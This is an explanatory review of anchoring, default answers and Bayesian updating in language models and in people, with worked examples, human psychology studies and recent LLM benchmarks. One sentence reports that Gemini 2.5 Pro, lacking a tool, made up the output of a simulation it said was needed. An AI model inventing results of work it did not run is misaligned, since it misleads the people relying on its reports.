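# Anchoring and default answers in language models, and whether experimental feedback corrects them

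## What a prior is and what feedback should do to it

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights, which developers set during training and then normally leave alone. During a task, only the context changes. The context is the text supplied to the model, including the request, any documents, and a record of what has happened so far. If a model starts a task with a wrong idea, therefore, only text in the context can lead it to drop that idea.

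This matters when people use a model to choose a sequence of experiments, as they now do in genetics, chemistry and programming. The model proposes an experiment, a laboratory or another program runs it, and the result goes into the context before the model proposes the next one. Models start with expectations from training, which are often good. Researchers disagree about whether the results correct those expectations, leave them unchanged or strengthen them.

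### The basic terms

A model's *prior* is the answer or choice its frozen weights favour before it sees any results from the task. For example, in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) had small open models complete sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", in 50 wordings, without showing them any earlier flips. Every model favoured heads. Those without instruction training (the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) mostly kept giving heads a probability of 60 to 80% even when the researchers wrote a different bias into the prompt. A *domain prior* is a prior about a particular subject, such as the expectation that most sponge cakes bake at around 180 °C.

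An *anchor* is a value shown before a judgement that pulls the judgement toward itself. Suppose somebody mentions that a neighbour bakes her cake for 70 minutes, asks how long to bake a different one, and is told 45 minutes. If the neighbour's time had been 20 minutes, the answer would have been 35. The *anchoring index* is the difference between the two estimates divided by the difference between the two anchors, here (45 − 35)/(70 − 20) = 0.2. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved as much as the anchors did.

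*Default bias* is giving the same habitual answer to requests whose details call for different ones, as when a recipe assistant recommends half an hour at 180 °C for both cupcakes and a deep fruit cake. It can occur without a number in the prompt.

A *static prompt* is a single request with a single answer, and the model receives no results afterwards, as when someone asks for a recipe and never reports how the cake turned out. With *iterative feedback*, the baker reports that the middle was raw, gets a revised recipe and bakes again, while the earlier attempts stay in the context. The model may or may not use this record. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests model agents in unfamiliar games, includes an example of each from a game about serving dishes at banquets. An agent running on GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three separate episodes, though dishes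 in that position had sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. An agent running on Kimi K3 compared the successful dishes, worked out that sourness was irrelevant, used a later success to rule out temperature, and then tested saltiness. These are single runs, so they don't show how common either behaviour is.

### Bayes' rule as the yardstick

Calling a model stubborn presupposes some account of how far it ought to have moved. The usual account is Bayes' rule. In words: take the probability of a hypothesis before the new data, multiply it by how probable the hypothesis made those data, and rescale so that the probabilities of all the competing hypotheses still sum to 1. In symbols, for a hypothesis $H$ and data $D$,

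$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}.$$

Here $P(H)$ is the prior and $P(H \mid D)$ is the posterior. The probability of the data given the hypothesis, $P(D \mid H)$, is called the *likelihood*, a name the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* describes as "unfortunate, but now unavoidable". The likelihood is easy to confuse with $P(H \mid D)$, the probability of the hypothesis given the data. The denominator $P(D)$ rescales the product.

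Experiments usually arrive one after another, so each posterior serves as the prior for the next, as Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) set out in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. If the outcomes are independent given the hypothesis, updating on ten results one at a time gives the same posterior as updating on all ten together. One way to check a model is therefore to see whether its estimates match under both methods. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) delivered the same coin flips either one per conversational turn or all in one prompt, and the smaller models produced visibly different estimates.

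Bayes' rule does not specify where the first prior should come from. Philosophers call this the problem of the priors, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates it with an observer who has seen a hundred ravens, all black. Depending on the prior, the observer's confidence that the next raven will be black may rise or fall without breaking the Bayesian rules. Language models pose a more practical problem, because nobody wrote their prior down. Researchers have to measure it, and they often measure only which answer it favours, not how strongly.

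### Eighty per cent meets two out of ten

The firmness makes a large difference, as a small example shows. Take a belief that some option succeeds 80% of the time, as firm as if it rested on 20 past trials with 16 successes and 4 failures. Statisticians write this as Beta(16, 4), a spread of probability over possible success rates. The mean of Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$) is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and after $k$ successes in $n$ new trials the distribution becomes Beta($\alpha + k$, $\beta + n - k$). Updating is just counting. If ten new trials now bring 2 successes and 8 failures,

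$$\text{Beta}(16, 4) \;\rightarrow\; \text{Beta}(18, 12), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{18}{30} = 60\%.$$

A weighted average of 20 old trials at 80% and 10 new ones at 20% gives the same figure, 60%. The evidence warrants a drop from 80% to 60%, and we can compare other answers by how much of that drop they reflect.

| Estimate after the ten trials | Share of the warranted move | Name |
|---|---|---|
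| 85% | −0.25 | amplification |
| 80% | 0 | retention |
| 75% | 0.25 | entrenchment |
| 60% | 1 | correct update |
| 20% | 3 | overreaction |

*Entrenchment* is any change in belief smaller than the evidence warrants, including no change at all, which is called *retention*. *Overreaction* is any change larger than the evidence warrants. In *amplification*, the belief moves in the wrong direction and becomes stronger after bad results.

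The correct answer, 60%, is still three times the 20% success rate in the new data. Someone who saw only those ten trials might well conclude, wrongly, that a model answering 60% had updated too little, because the rule can require keeping part of a prior. How much to keep depends on how many trials the prior rests on. If the 80% had rested on 200 trials, the same ten results would lower it only to 77%; if it had rested on 4, they would lower it to 37%. In the original case, two more batches with 2 successes in 10 would lower the estimate from 60% to 50% and then 44%, so a prior that hasn't changed after thirty such results is much more suspicious than one that hasn't changed after three.

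Gupta, Corona and colleagues found that small models update roughly this way on coin flips, starting from their tilt toward heads, and attributed most of the remaining error to the starting point rather than the updating. The fit improved when they discounted old flips by multiplying both counts by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 before adding each new result. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the total count levels off at $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$, so the estimate never rests on much more than the last ten flips. Some discounting makes sense here because their coin switched from 75% heads to 25% halfway through, but with a coin that never changes, it would be an overreaction to recent runs.

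Samanta and colleagues tested seven open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on coins whose bias stayed fixed over 100 flips. The models' estimates generally moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones frequently moved toward 0 or 1 when Bayes' rule gave a much more moderate estimate. A test that scores only the final guess would miss these errors, because "heads" is the right guess for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, whether the model estimates that chance at 76% or 99%. The effect of size is unclear. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models update more consistently with the rule, but Gupta and Corona's group found no clear benefit of size in a model family with up to 12 billion parameters.

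The best results come from models that write out their reasoning before answering. Filbry and colleagues invented families of proteins, gave models the prior and the likelihoods, and asked for the posterior after each experiment. Models that answered directly were far off within a few experiments, but the same models came close to the exact posterior with reasoning switched on. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but made up its output. When given a Python environment, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal reasoner.

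Current models can therefore do the arithmetic of updating. But the proteins were fictional and the prompt stated the prior, so nothing in the weights conflicted with it. This result doesn't establish whether a model does the same calculation when the prior is its own and unstated.

### An updated state and frozen weights

Engineers already have programs that learn from a series of trials. A *classical optimiser* is a search algorithm that updates its own numerical state after each result. Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, a study of GPU code, set the two kinds of system side by side. The classical optimiser picks the next candidate $x$ from its current state $\theta$ alone:

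$$x_{k+1} = q(\theta_k).$$

Once the measured result $y$ is in, an update rule $U$ computes a new state from the old state, the candidate and the result:

$$\theta_{k+1} = U(\theta_k, x_{k+1}, y_{k+1}).$$ In Bayesian optimisation, $\theta$ describes an estimate of the unknown function together with the uncertainty at each point. In CMA-ES, another standard method, it describes the centre, size and shape of a cloud from which the algorithm draws its next candidates. The starting state holds no information about the task. A model agent picks the next candidate from its weights, which now take the symbol $\theta$, together with its context $c$:

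$$x_{k+1} = q(\theta, c_k).$$

The surrounding software, $\pi$, then adds the candidate and its result to the context:

$$c_{k+1} = \pi(c_k, x_{k+1}, y_{k+1}).$$ The weights carry no step number because they never change. Feedback alters what goes into the model and leaves alone the machinery that turns it into a proposal.

A reasoning model that computes a correct posterior from its context loses nothing by having frozen weights, because a context can in principle carry everything that $\theta_k$ carries. The classical optimiser's update rule $U$ is also fixed, but it guarantees that each measurement counts, whereas nothing guarantees that a language model will give the tenth line of its history the right weight. *BED-LLM* (2025) describes putting the history in the context as the natural, computationally light way to update a model's beliefs, but reports that it often leaves beliefs inconsistent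 with past observations. Frozen weights make that failure possible, and only experiments can establish how often it happens.

### Exploring and exploiting

In a feedback loop, an agent updates its beliefs and also chooses which evidence to collect. It can *exploit*, taking the option that looks best so far, or *explore*, trying one it knows little about. It needs to balance the two, because it may settle permanently on a mediocre option if it only exploits and will never use what it has found if it only explores.

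One standard compromise, the upper confidence bound, scores each option by its estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty, $\mu + \kappa\sigma$, and picks the highest. The option from the worked example now has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of about 9 points. An untried option, with every success rate equally probable, has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of about 29 points. The familiar option wins when $\kappa = 0$, but when $\kappa = 1$ the scores are 69 and 79, so the rule picks the untried one.

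This makes a stuck prior harder to diagnose. An agent that keeps returning to its favourite option may have updated correctly and be exploiting what it learned. Redko and colleagues found that models searched greedily in this way when the functions' formulas were withheld, proposing points close to the best so far even when told to act as a Bayesian optimiser. A prior can also survive because the agent never collects the evidence against it. In a gem-crafting game from *Learn2Play Bench*, one agent's only attempt at fusing gems, jade with opal, produced slag. Its revised instructions then ruled out every higher-tier fusion, including combinations it had never tested, so it could no longer discover that the rule was wrong. Its score stayed at 83 for the last three episodes.

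### Did the feedback do anything?

An agent's final score does not show whether feedback changed its choices. An agent with a good prior can ignore every result and still finish well by trying options it could have listed before the first trial. Its best score so far will still rise over the trials, as it does in random search. Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, had a model choose training settings for a network that simulates physical equations. The model's typical first proposal, made before it had received any scores, beat 91.7% of randomly drawn settings. A bad final score does not show that an agent ignored feedback either, since the agent may have attended closely to its results and misinterpreted them.

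The *shuffled-feedback test* checks whether a model uses feedback by reassigning outcomes among its past proposals. Suppose a baker has tried 160, 170, 180 and 190 °C and scored the cakes 9, 6, 4 and 2. This record points to a cooler oven. If the experimenter reverses the scores, so that 160 °C gets the 2 and 190 °C the 9, the record points to a hotter one. An agent that recommends 180 °C either way is not using the link between temperature and outcome. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) ran the test on gene screens in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*. They explain that random re-pairing breaks the connection between candidates and outcomes while keeping the overall distribution of each the same.

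A model may give different answers to the same prompt, so a change after shuffling can't be interpreted without knowing how much answers vary when the prompt is simply repeated. Chan and Mora Jimenez therefore re-ran identical prompts, and added a control that rewrote every score in another notation (0.0129 as 1.29e-2) while leaving it attached to the right setting. They also measured the next proposal itself. This is more sensitive than running a whole campaign on shuffled results and counting successes, because an agent could make quite different choices and still end up with the same total.

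Shuffled feedback also differs from no feedback because a false record can mislead. Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, therefore compared true, shuffled and absent feedback, while *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) uses withheld labels as its control. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), on agents that look things up with tools, explains why all three conditions are useful. Comparing clean evidence with none measures how much good evidence helps, and comparing corrupted evidence with none shows whether trusting a bad source leaves the agent worse off than relying on its own knowledge. An experiment with only true and shuffled feedback can't separate these two effects.

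Even a clean positive result, in which shuffling changes the next proposal, shows only that the model used the pairing of choices and outcomes somehow. Chan and Mora Jimenez are explicit that this does not make the response rational or useful. A null result is also hard to interpret. The reasoner whose 80% rested on 200 trials would shift by only three points after ten dismal results, and a coarse test could easily miss this small but correct shift. To tell that reasoner apart from an entrenched model, the experimenter needs a task with a known correct posterior, or at least some independent measure of how firm the prior was.

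## Anchoring and default choices in people

In the early 1970s, psychologists began measuring how much arbitrary numbers shift people's judgements towards them. Their experiments produced the anchoring index, and fifty years later psychologists still disagree about why anchoring happens.

### The wheel of fortune

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known anchoring experiment in 1974. Participants watched the experimenter spin a wheel of fortune with numbers from 0 to 100. They then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% in the group that saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

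Tversky and Kahneman also showed that people can supply an anchor themselves. They gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. One group saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and the other saw the same numbers in descending order. Hardly anyone can finish that in five seconds, so the students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there. The product of the first four numbers is 24 in the ascending version and 1,680 in the descending one. The median estimate was 512 for the ascending version and 2,250 for the descending one, while the correct answer is 40,320.

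Even a person's own best guess may act as an anchor. Several researchers asked people for a low and a high value that should bracket an unknown quantity 98% of the time. In most of these studies, the true value fell outside the range about 30% of the time instead of 2%. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from their best guess and don't move far enough from it in either direction.

### Deriving the anchoring index

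A gap of 20 points between two groups means little until we know how far apart the anchors were. Suppose that an estimate $e$ is a weighted average of the anchor $a$ and the estimate $b$ that the person would have given without it:

$$e = (1-w)\,b + w\,a.$$

If the experimenter assigns people to the groups at random, $b$ is the same in both groups on average. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's removes it, which leaves

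$$w = \frac{e_{\text{high}} - e_{\text{low}}}{a_{\text{high}} - a_{\text{low}}}.$$

This is the anchoring index. For the wheel it is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36, so the number on the wheel had a little over a third of the weight in people's answers. Putting 0.36 into the first equation implies that people would have guessed about 34% without a wheel.

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, added a calibration group that estimated every quantity without an anchor, which made it possible to check that kind of inference. They set the low anchor at the 15th percentile of the calibration group's estimates and the high anchor at the 85th, so that the anchors were comparably extreme on every question. They could also convert each anchored estimate into a percentile of the calibration group's estimates, which puts answers in different units, such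 as miles and births, on the same scale.

One of their questions was about the length of the Mississippi. The calibration group's median estimate was 800 miles. People who first considered whether the river was longer or shorter than 70 miles gave a median of 300, and those who considered 2,000 miles gave 1,500. The index is (1,500 − 300)/(2,000 − 70), or 0.62. We can also use the calibration median to calculate each anchor's pull separately, which is 500/730, or 0.68, for the low anchor and 700/1,200, or 0.58, for the high one. Because these differ, the weighted average is only an approximation, and the index averages over anchors that may differ in strength.

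A positive index isn't automatically an error. Somebody who knows little about American rivers could reasonably take a question about 2,000 miles as a hint that the answer lies in that region. If we describe both the person's own belief and the hint with normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives the weight the hint deserves:

$$w = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_a^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the person's own belief and $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of the hint's error. A firm belief should move less than a vague one. But a spin of a wheel carries no information about Africa, so its weight should be zero, and a weight of 0.36 is hard to justify on these grounds.

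### Where anchoring replicates and where it fails

Anchoring in factual estimates has held up better than many findings in psychology. In 2014 the Many Labs project, in which teams in several countries repeated 13 well-known experiments, asked more than 5,000 people four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions. The researchers told participants whether the quantity was above or below the anchor, for instance that Chicago has more than 200,000 inhabitants, instead of asking them to judge this themselves. The last column gives the index calculated from the group means.

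| Quantity | Low anchor | High anchor | Mean after low | Mean after high | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Births per day in the US | 100 | 50,000 | 3,200 | 26,700 | 0.47 |
| Population of Chicago | 200,000 | 5 million | 1.03 million | 3.00 million | 0.41 |
| Height of Everest (feet) | 2,000 | 45,500 | 11,800 | 34,500 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco to New York (miles) | 1,500 | 6,000 | 2,850 | 3,990 | 0.25 |

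The index is lowest for the distance across the United States, which many people can roughly estimate, and nearly twice as high for daily births, which few can. The Bayesian formula predicts this pattern. The project reported a larger standardised effect than the original study, but the raw gap between the groups was smaller on all four questions. The raw estimates are safer to compare, because a standardised effect also depends on how much individual answers vary and how the researchers calculate it.

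Absurd anchors also shift people's estimates, though less strongly. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler asked people whether Gandhi died before or after the age of 9, or before or after the age of 140. The first group guessed on average that he died at 50 and the second at 67, which gives an anchoring index of 0.13. Warning people about an anchor also does little. In one experiment, people saw an anchor and then estimated how many physicians the local phone book listed. The experimenters told some of them that the number would contaminate their answers and asked them to correct for it, but this group still gave higher estimates than people who had seen no anchor.

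Anchors also affect judgments outside quizzes. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report in *Anchoring effect* that a sentencing demand of 34 months instead of 12 lengthened sentences by almost 8 months. The anchoring index is again about 0.36, although a sentencing demand is at least relevant to the case.

Evidence that anchors affect the prices people will accept is mixed. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy items such as wine and a cordless keyboard at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, under rules that rewarded honesty. Those with higher digits offered considerably more for every product. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, who repeated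 the procedure and found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods, whether people were buying or selling, and none for lotteries. A Swedish replication that, like the original, used identity numbers did find the effect.

One possible explanation is that people treat a social security number as a hint from the experimenter but recognize that a random draw is meaningless. In a related study, about a third of participants called the anchor informative, but their answers correlated with it only a quarter as strongly as the other participants' answers did. That is the opposite of what this explanation predicts, and the question remains open.

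Seemingly trivial details of procedure can change an experiment's results, whether the participants are people or language models. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, obtained anchoring indices ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive across 2,430 versions of an experiment with language models.

### Rival explanations

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to *insufficient adjustment*, in which people start at the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. In a later version by Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich, people stop at the first value that seems plausible. Somebody who finds anything from 25% to 45% plausible for the African countries will stop at 25% when starting from 10 and at 45% when starting from 65. People in a hurry should therefore end up closer to the anchor, because they have less time to adjust.

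Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, wrote this down as a series of jumps. If each jump covers a distance $s$, one jump takes $p$ seconds and the person makes at most $n$ of them, the total adjustment after $t$ seconds is

$$s \times \min\left(\left\lfloor t/p \right\rfloor,\; n\right).$$

Röseler and colleagues tested the effect of time on anchoring in four preregistered studies with 898 participants and found none in any of them. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a number half or double the true length. High anchors raised the estimates by about 1,570 km on average. People with a two-minute limit finished in roughly half the time the others took but were not significantly more anchored. However, they did not report feeling more pressed for time, which weakens the test. Röseler and colleagues would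 discard the present version of the adjustment theory, but they still consider adjustment the most promising idea in the field.

Mussweiler and Strack proposed *selective accessibility* instead. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer than 2,000 miles, a person considers the possibility that it is about that long and recalls facts that fit, such as how many states it passes through. These facts are still fresh when the person makes the estimate. If the anchor works this way, by changing which evidence comes to mind, its effect should depend on what the person knows about the particular object, and it could last. Mussweiler did find anchoring a week after the comparison. But Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) found no evidence for selective accessibility in the five experiments they report in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory of anchoring*, although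 anchoring itself was robust. Four of the experiments used a test from the earlier literature that should reveal the mechanism, and the fifth used another method.

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon argued that an anchor may change how people use a scale without changing what they believe about the object. After judging the weight of a wolf, people give a lower estimate for a giraffe. On this account, the giraffe seems as heavy as before, but 1,000 pounds now seems like a larger amount. The theory, called scale distortion, predicts that the effect disappears when the second answer uses a different scale, and Frederick and Mochon found that it does. It also suggests that considering other numbers on the same scale should remove an anchor's effect. *Anchoring without scale distortion* (2021) reports a test in which people answered twelve questions about other values on the same scale between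 each anchor and its estimate. The original anchors still influenced the estimates, while the number people had considered immediately beforehand had little effect.

In the *resource-rational* account, people still adjust from an anchor, but stopping early is not a mistake. In the model of Falk Lieder and his collaborators, a person starts at the anchor and repeatedly considers a small random change. The person always accepts a change to a more plausible value, and accepts a change to a less plausible one with a probability equal to the ratio of the new value's plausibility to the current value's. After enough steps, the starting point no longer matters. But each step takes time and removes a roughly constant fraction of the remaining bias, so later steps reduce the bias less, and the best policy is to stop while some remains. People should therefore adjust more when errors matter more, and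 less when their time is more valuable.

Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested how penalties for errors and slowness affect anchoring. Participants predicted when a commuter's bus would leave and lost points for inaccuracy, slowness, both or neither. Before each prediction in the second experiment, they judged whether the bus would leave before or after a given time, which served as the anchor. The researchers estimated that participants moved 44% of the way from the anchor to the correct answer when they lost points only for errors, and 25% when they lost points only for slowness.

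The direction fits the theory, but the percentages are harder to interpret because the "correct" departure time was a random draw, so even an ideal forecaster would miss part of that distance. Röseler and colleagues also doubt that the task measures anchoring at all, because it is so unlike the usual ones. The two groups' findings on time may be compatible, since Lieder and colleagues let people decide how long to think and charged them for the time, whereas the river study imposed a deadline.

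Tests have found some evidence against each of the four explanations, and more than one process may be at work. We cannot use the anchoring index to distinguish between them, because it measures only how far estimates moved.

### Defaults and the status quo

The starting point for a choice can be an option rather than a number. In a *default effect*, people disproportionately keep an option that someone else has preselected. The closely related *status quo effect* is a preference for the existing arrangement.

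In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined moving to a state where residents were not donors unless they signed up, and 42% agreed to donate. A second group imagined a state where residents were donors unless they declined, and 82% stayed in. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% agreed to donate.

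When people in the third group had to decide, most were willing to donate, so the opt-in default hid a preference that the opt-out default happened to match. Effort can't explain much of the difference, because switching takes one click in an online questionnaire. People may read a default as a recommendation, or they may feel that giving up the existing arrangement is a loss. Both explanations differ from default bias as a habit, where people give a stock answer of their own that nobody preselected.

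### What repeated outcomes do to beliefs

Apart from the bus task, the experiments so far ended once people gave an answer. In a separate line of research, experimenters give people evidence and compare their revised beliefs with Bayes' rule. Ward Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in Human Information Processing*, described a simple version with two bags of poker chips. One bag is 70% red and 30% blue, and the other is the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, replacing each one, and 8 are red.

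Every red chip multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly red bag by 7/3, and every blue chip divides them by the same amount. Four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, which leaves odds of $(7/3)^4$, or about 30 to 1, and a probability of 97%. People typically answer between 70% and 80%. An answer of 75% corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, where independent pieces of evidence add up, that is about a third of the way from even odds to the correct answer.

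Edwards called this *conservatism*, and it is entrenchment in the sense of the previous section. But the bags were equally likely at the start, so nobody was defending a favourite hypothesis. People may underrate how much evidence each chip provides, combine that evidence badly, or dislike giving extreme numbers.

Other experiments find the opposite error, and the strength of the evidence seems to explain much of the difference. Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, propose that people know which way to move but are unsure how far. Someone who goes from 50% to 65% after any piece of good news overreacts if the news warrants 55% and underreacts if it warrants 90%. The researchers found too much movement after weak signals and too little after strong ones in laboratory tasks, sports betting and financial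 markets. Edwards's result fits this pattern, because his twelve chips together make a strong signal. An experiment with a single strength of evidence therefore can't establish whether a person generally underreacts or overreacts.

When people do hold a prior about the subject, it can survive data that contradict it. Loren and Jean Chapman showed untrained judges a series of imaginary psychiatric patients, each with a diagnosis and a drawing by the patient, then asked how often each diagnosis had gone with each feature of the drawings. The judges greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes, an association from clinical folklore. The belief persisted even when suspiciousness and peculiar eyes were negatively related in the cases they had just seen.

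People can also learn a false lesson from experience even when they pay attention. Tversky and Kahneman described flight instructors who had noticed that trainees usually landed worse after praise and better after harsh criticism, and who concluded that praise does harm. But an exceptionally smooth or rough landing is partly due to luck, so the next landing will usually be worse after a smooth one and better after a rough one, whatever the instructor says. The instructors had observed the outcomes correctly, and seeing more of them would only have made them more confident in their conclusion.

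The bus experiment offers some evidence on anchoring itself. Participants saw the actual departure time after every prediction, 20 times in each of four scenarios. They still predicted an average delay of 12.06 minutes after a high anchor and 10.03 minutes after a low one. In the example scenario the two buses ran 20 minutes apart, which would put the index at about 0.1. Feedback did not eliminate the effect, but Lieder and colleagues do not report whether it shrank from the first trial to the last.

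### Anchored prices in repeated markets

Economists have reason to care whether anchoring survives repetition, because they often expect markets to weed out arbitrary valuations. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested this by asking people how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise, which has no familiar price. People who had first considered a higher sum demanded more, and the difference persisted as they gained experience of the noise. When participants bid against one another over several rounds, members of the same group came to ask for similar amounts, but groups with different anchors still asked for different amounts.

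The market might fail to correct anchoring here because nobody can look up the correct payment for enduring a noise, whereas a forecaster who gets a bus's departure time wrong finds out. The other bidders had started from the same anchor, so it had already influenced their bids.

The original effect may be smaller than it first appeared. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated one of the noise experiments and found a much weaker effect. In 2020, Konstantinos Ioannidis and Theo Offerman tried to measure whether an auction reduces anchoring. They asked people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at a price set by two dice, put them through an auction, and then asked for the lowest amount they would accept instead of the wine. The dice had no effect on the valuations, so the experiment couldn't show whether an auction reduces anchoring.

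## Numbers in the prompt that shift a model's estimate

Language models also shift their estimates towards numbers that have nothing to do with the question. The size of the shift varies by model, from no shift at all to returning the irrelevant number as the answer. The experiments that measure this use static prompts, so they show how far a number in the context can move an estimate, but not whether later results would move it back.

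### Early findings

In 2022, Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt used human biases as a guide to where language models might fail. They tested models that write code and found that OpenAI's Codex adjusted its programs towards sample code in the prompt. In 2024, Jiaxu Lou and Yifan Sun tested numerical hints on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The hints shifted the models' answers even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, asked for the relevant principles first, told the model to ignore the hint, or had it reflect on its answer. Lou and Sun concluded that the user has to collect hints from many angles so that no single one dominates. That may well work, but it changes the information in the prompt without changing how the model handles a single number.

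Some studies gave reason to hope that anchoring would fade without intervention. Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues reported in 2023 that intuitive errors common in earlier GPT models weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of anchoring questions called SynAnchors and tested 11 models on it. Larger models and those that reason before answering showed less anchoring. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) instructed models playing sellers to use anchoring as a bargaining tactic. The tactic influenced the negotiations, though reasoning models were again less susceptible.

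*Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, a pricing experiment, found an anchoring index of 13% for GPT-4o and 6% for GPT-4.5. The other models gave the same answer every time, whatever the anchor, which produces an index of zero. A model that gave one stock price for everything would also score zero, so the score alone doesn't show good judgement. Low sensitivity is also hard to interpret in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), where models counted the errors in a passage after the prompt had stated a count. Two Gemini models barely responded to the stated number, but they also undercounted throughout, so their low sensitivity is poor evidence of good judgement.

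### Known facts and invented quantities

Anchors shift a model's estimate much less when the model already has an answer. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with 150 to 160 questions in each condition. The median anchoring index was 0.000 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities, which the model could not have learned in training. People usually fall between these extremes because they tend to know a little about the quantity. In the Many Labs project, for example, their indices were 0.25 to 0.52.

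An index near 1 may reflect correct use of the number in the question rather than a severe bias. By the Bayesian formula given earlier, a hint deserves more weight when the reasoner's own belief is vaguer, and for an invented quantity that number is the only clue. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* gives this explanation equal standing with bias, and suggests separating the two with questions the model knows about to varying degrees. If the model is weighing the hint sensibly, its index should fall gradually as its knowledge improves.

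On 3 to 4% of the invented-quantity questions, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher. A few such answers would dominate an average, so the result is a median.

### The same number from two sources

An experimenter can also keep the number the same and change what the prompt says about its origin. A model should ignore a random number, but it should give weight to a figure from a good reference book unless it already knows the answer. AnchorBench (Yiderigun Borjigin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and introduces them into the prompt in different ways.

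*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used the same numbers in two conditions. The study had 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors. For each question, the high anchor was 1.5 times the true value and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. In one condition, the prompt attributed the number to an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the true quantity was higher or lower. In the other, it attributed the number to a "reliable reference source".

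Because the quantities differed so much in size, Jhang used a logarithmic version of the anchoring index:

$$AI = \frac{\ln e_{\text{high}} - \ln e_{\text{low}}}{\ln a_{\text{high}} - \ln a_{\text{low}}}.$$

Here $e$ is the model's estimate and $a$ the anchor. Take an invented example, a bridge 600 metres long, which gives anchors of 400 and 900. Suppose a model answers 500 after the random-number generator shows 400, and 720 after it shows 900. Then

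$$AI_{\text{irrelevant}} = \frac{\ln 720 - \ln 500}{\ln 900 - \ln 400} = \frac{0.365}{0.811} = 0.45.$$

The ordinary index would be 220/500, or 0.44, so the logarithm makes little difference here. But if another model's answers were about ten times as large, at 5,000 and 7,200, the anchors would have had the same proportional effect. The logarithmic index would still be 0.45, while the ordinary index would be 4.4. Using the logarithm therefore keeps a bad prior from being mistaken for extreme anchoring.

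If the first model answers 420 and 870 when the numbers come from the reference source, its index is $0.728/0.811$, or 0.90. The *source selectivity* is this index minus the irrelevant index, which is also 0.45. A selectivity near zero means that a random number shifts the model's estimate about as much as a number from a reference work. A model with high selectivity can still be inaccurate, since both anchors are wrong. A model that has memorised the length of the bridge should ignore them whatever their source.

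When the anchors were random numbers, Qwen3-8B, a small open model running without reasoning, had a mean anchoring index of about 0.95, meaning that it nearly repeated the numbers it was given. The mean index was 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b and also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer so many of the questions that Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for them. Factual quizzes are becoming useless for measuring anchoring in the best models because those models have little left to estimate.

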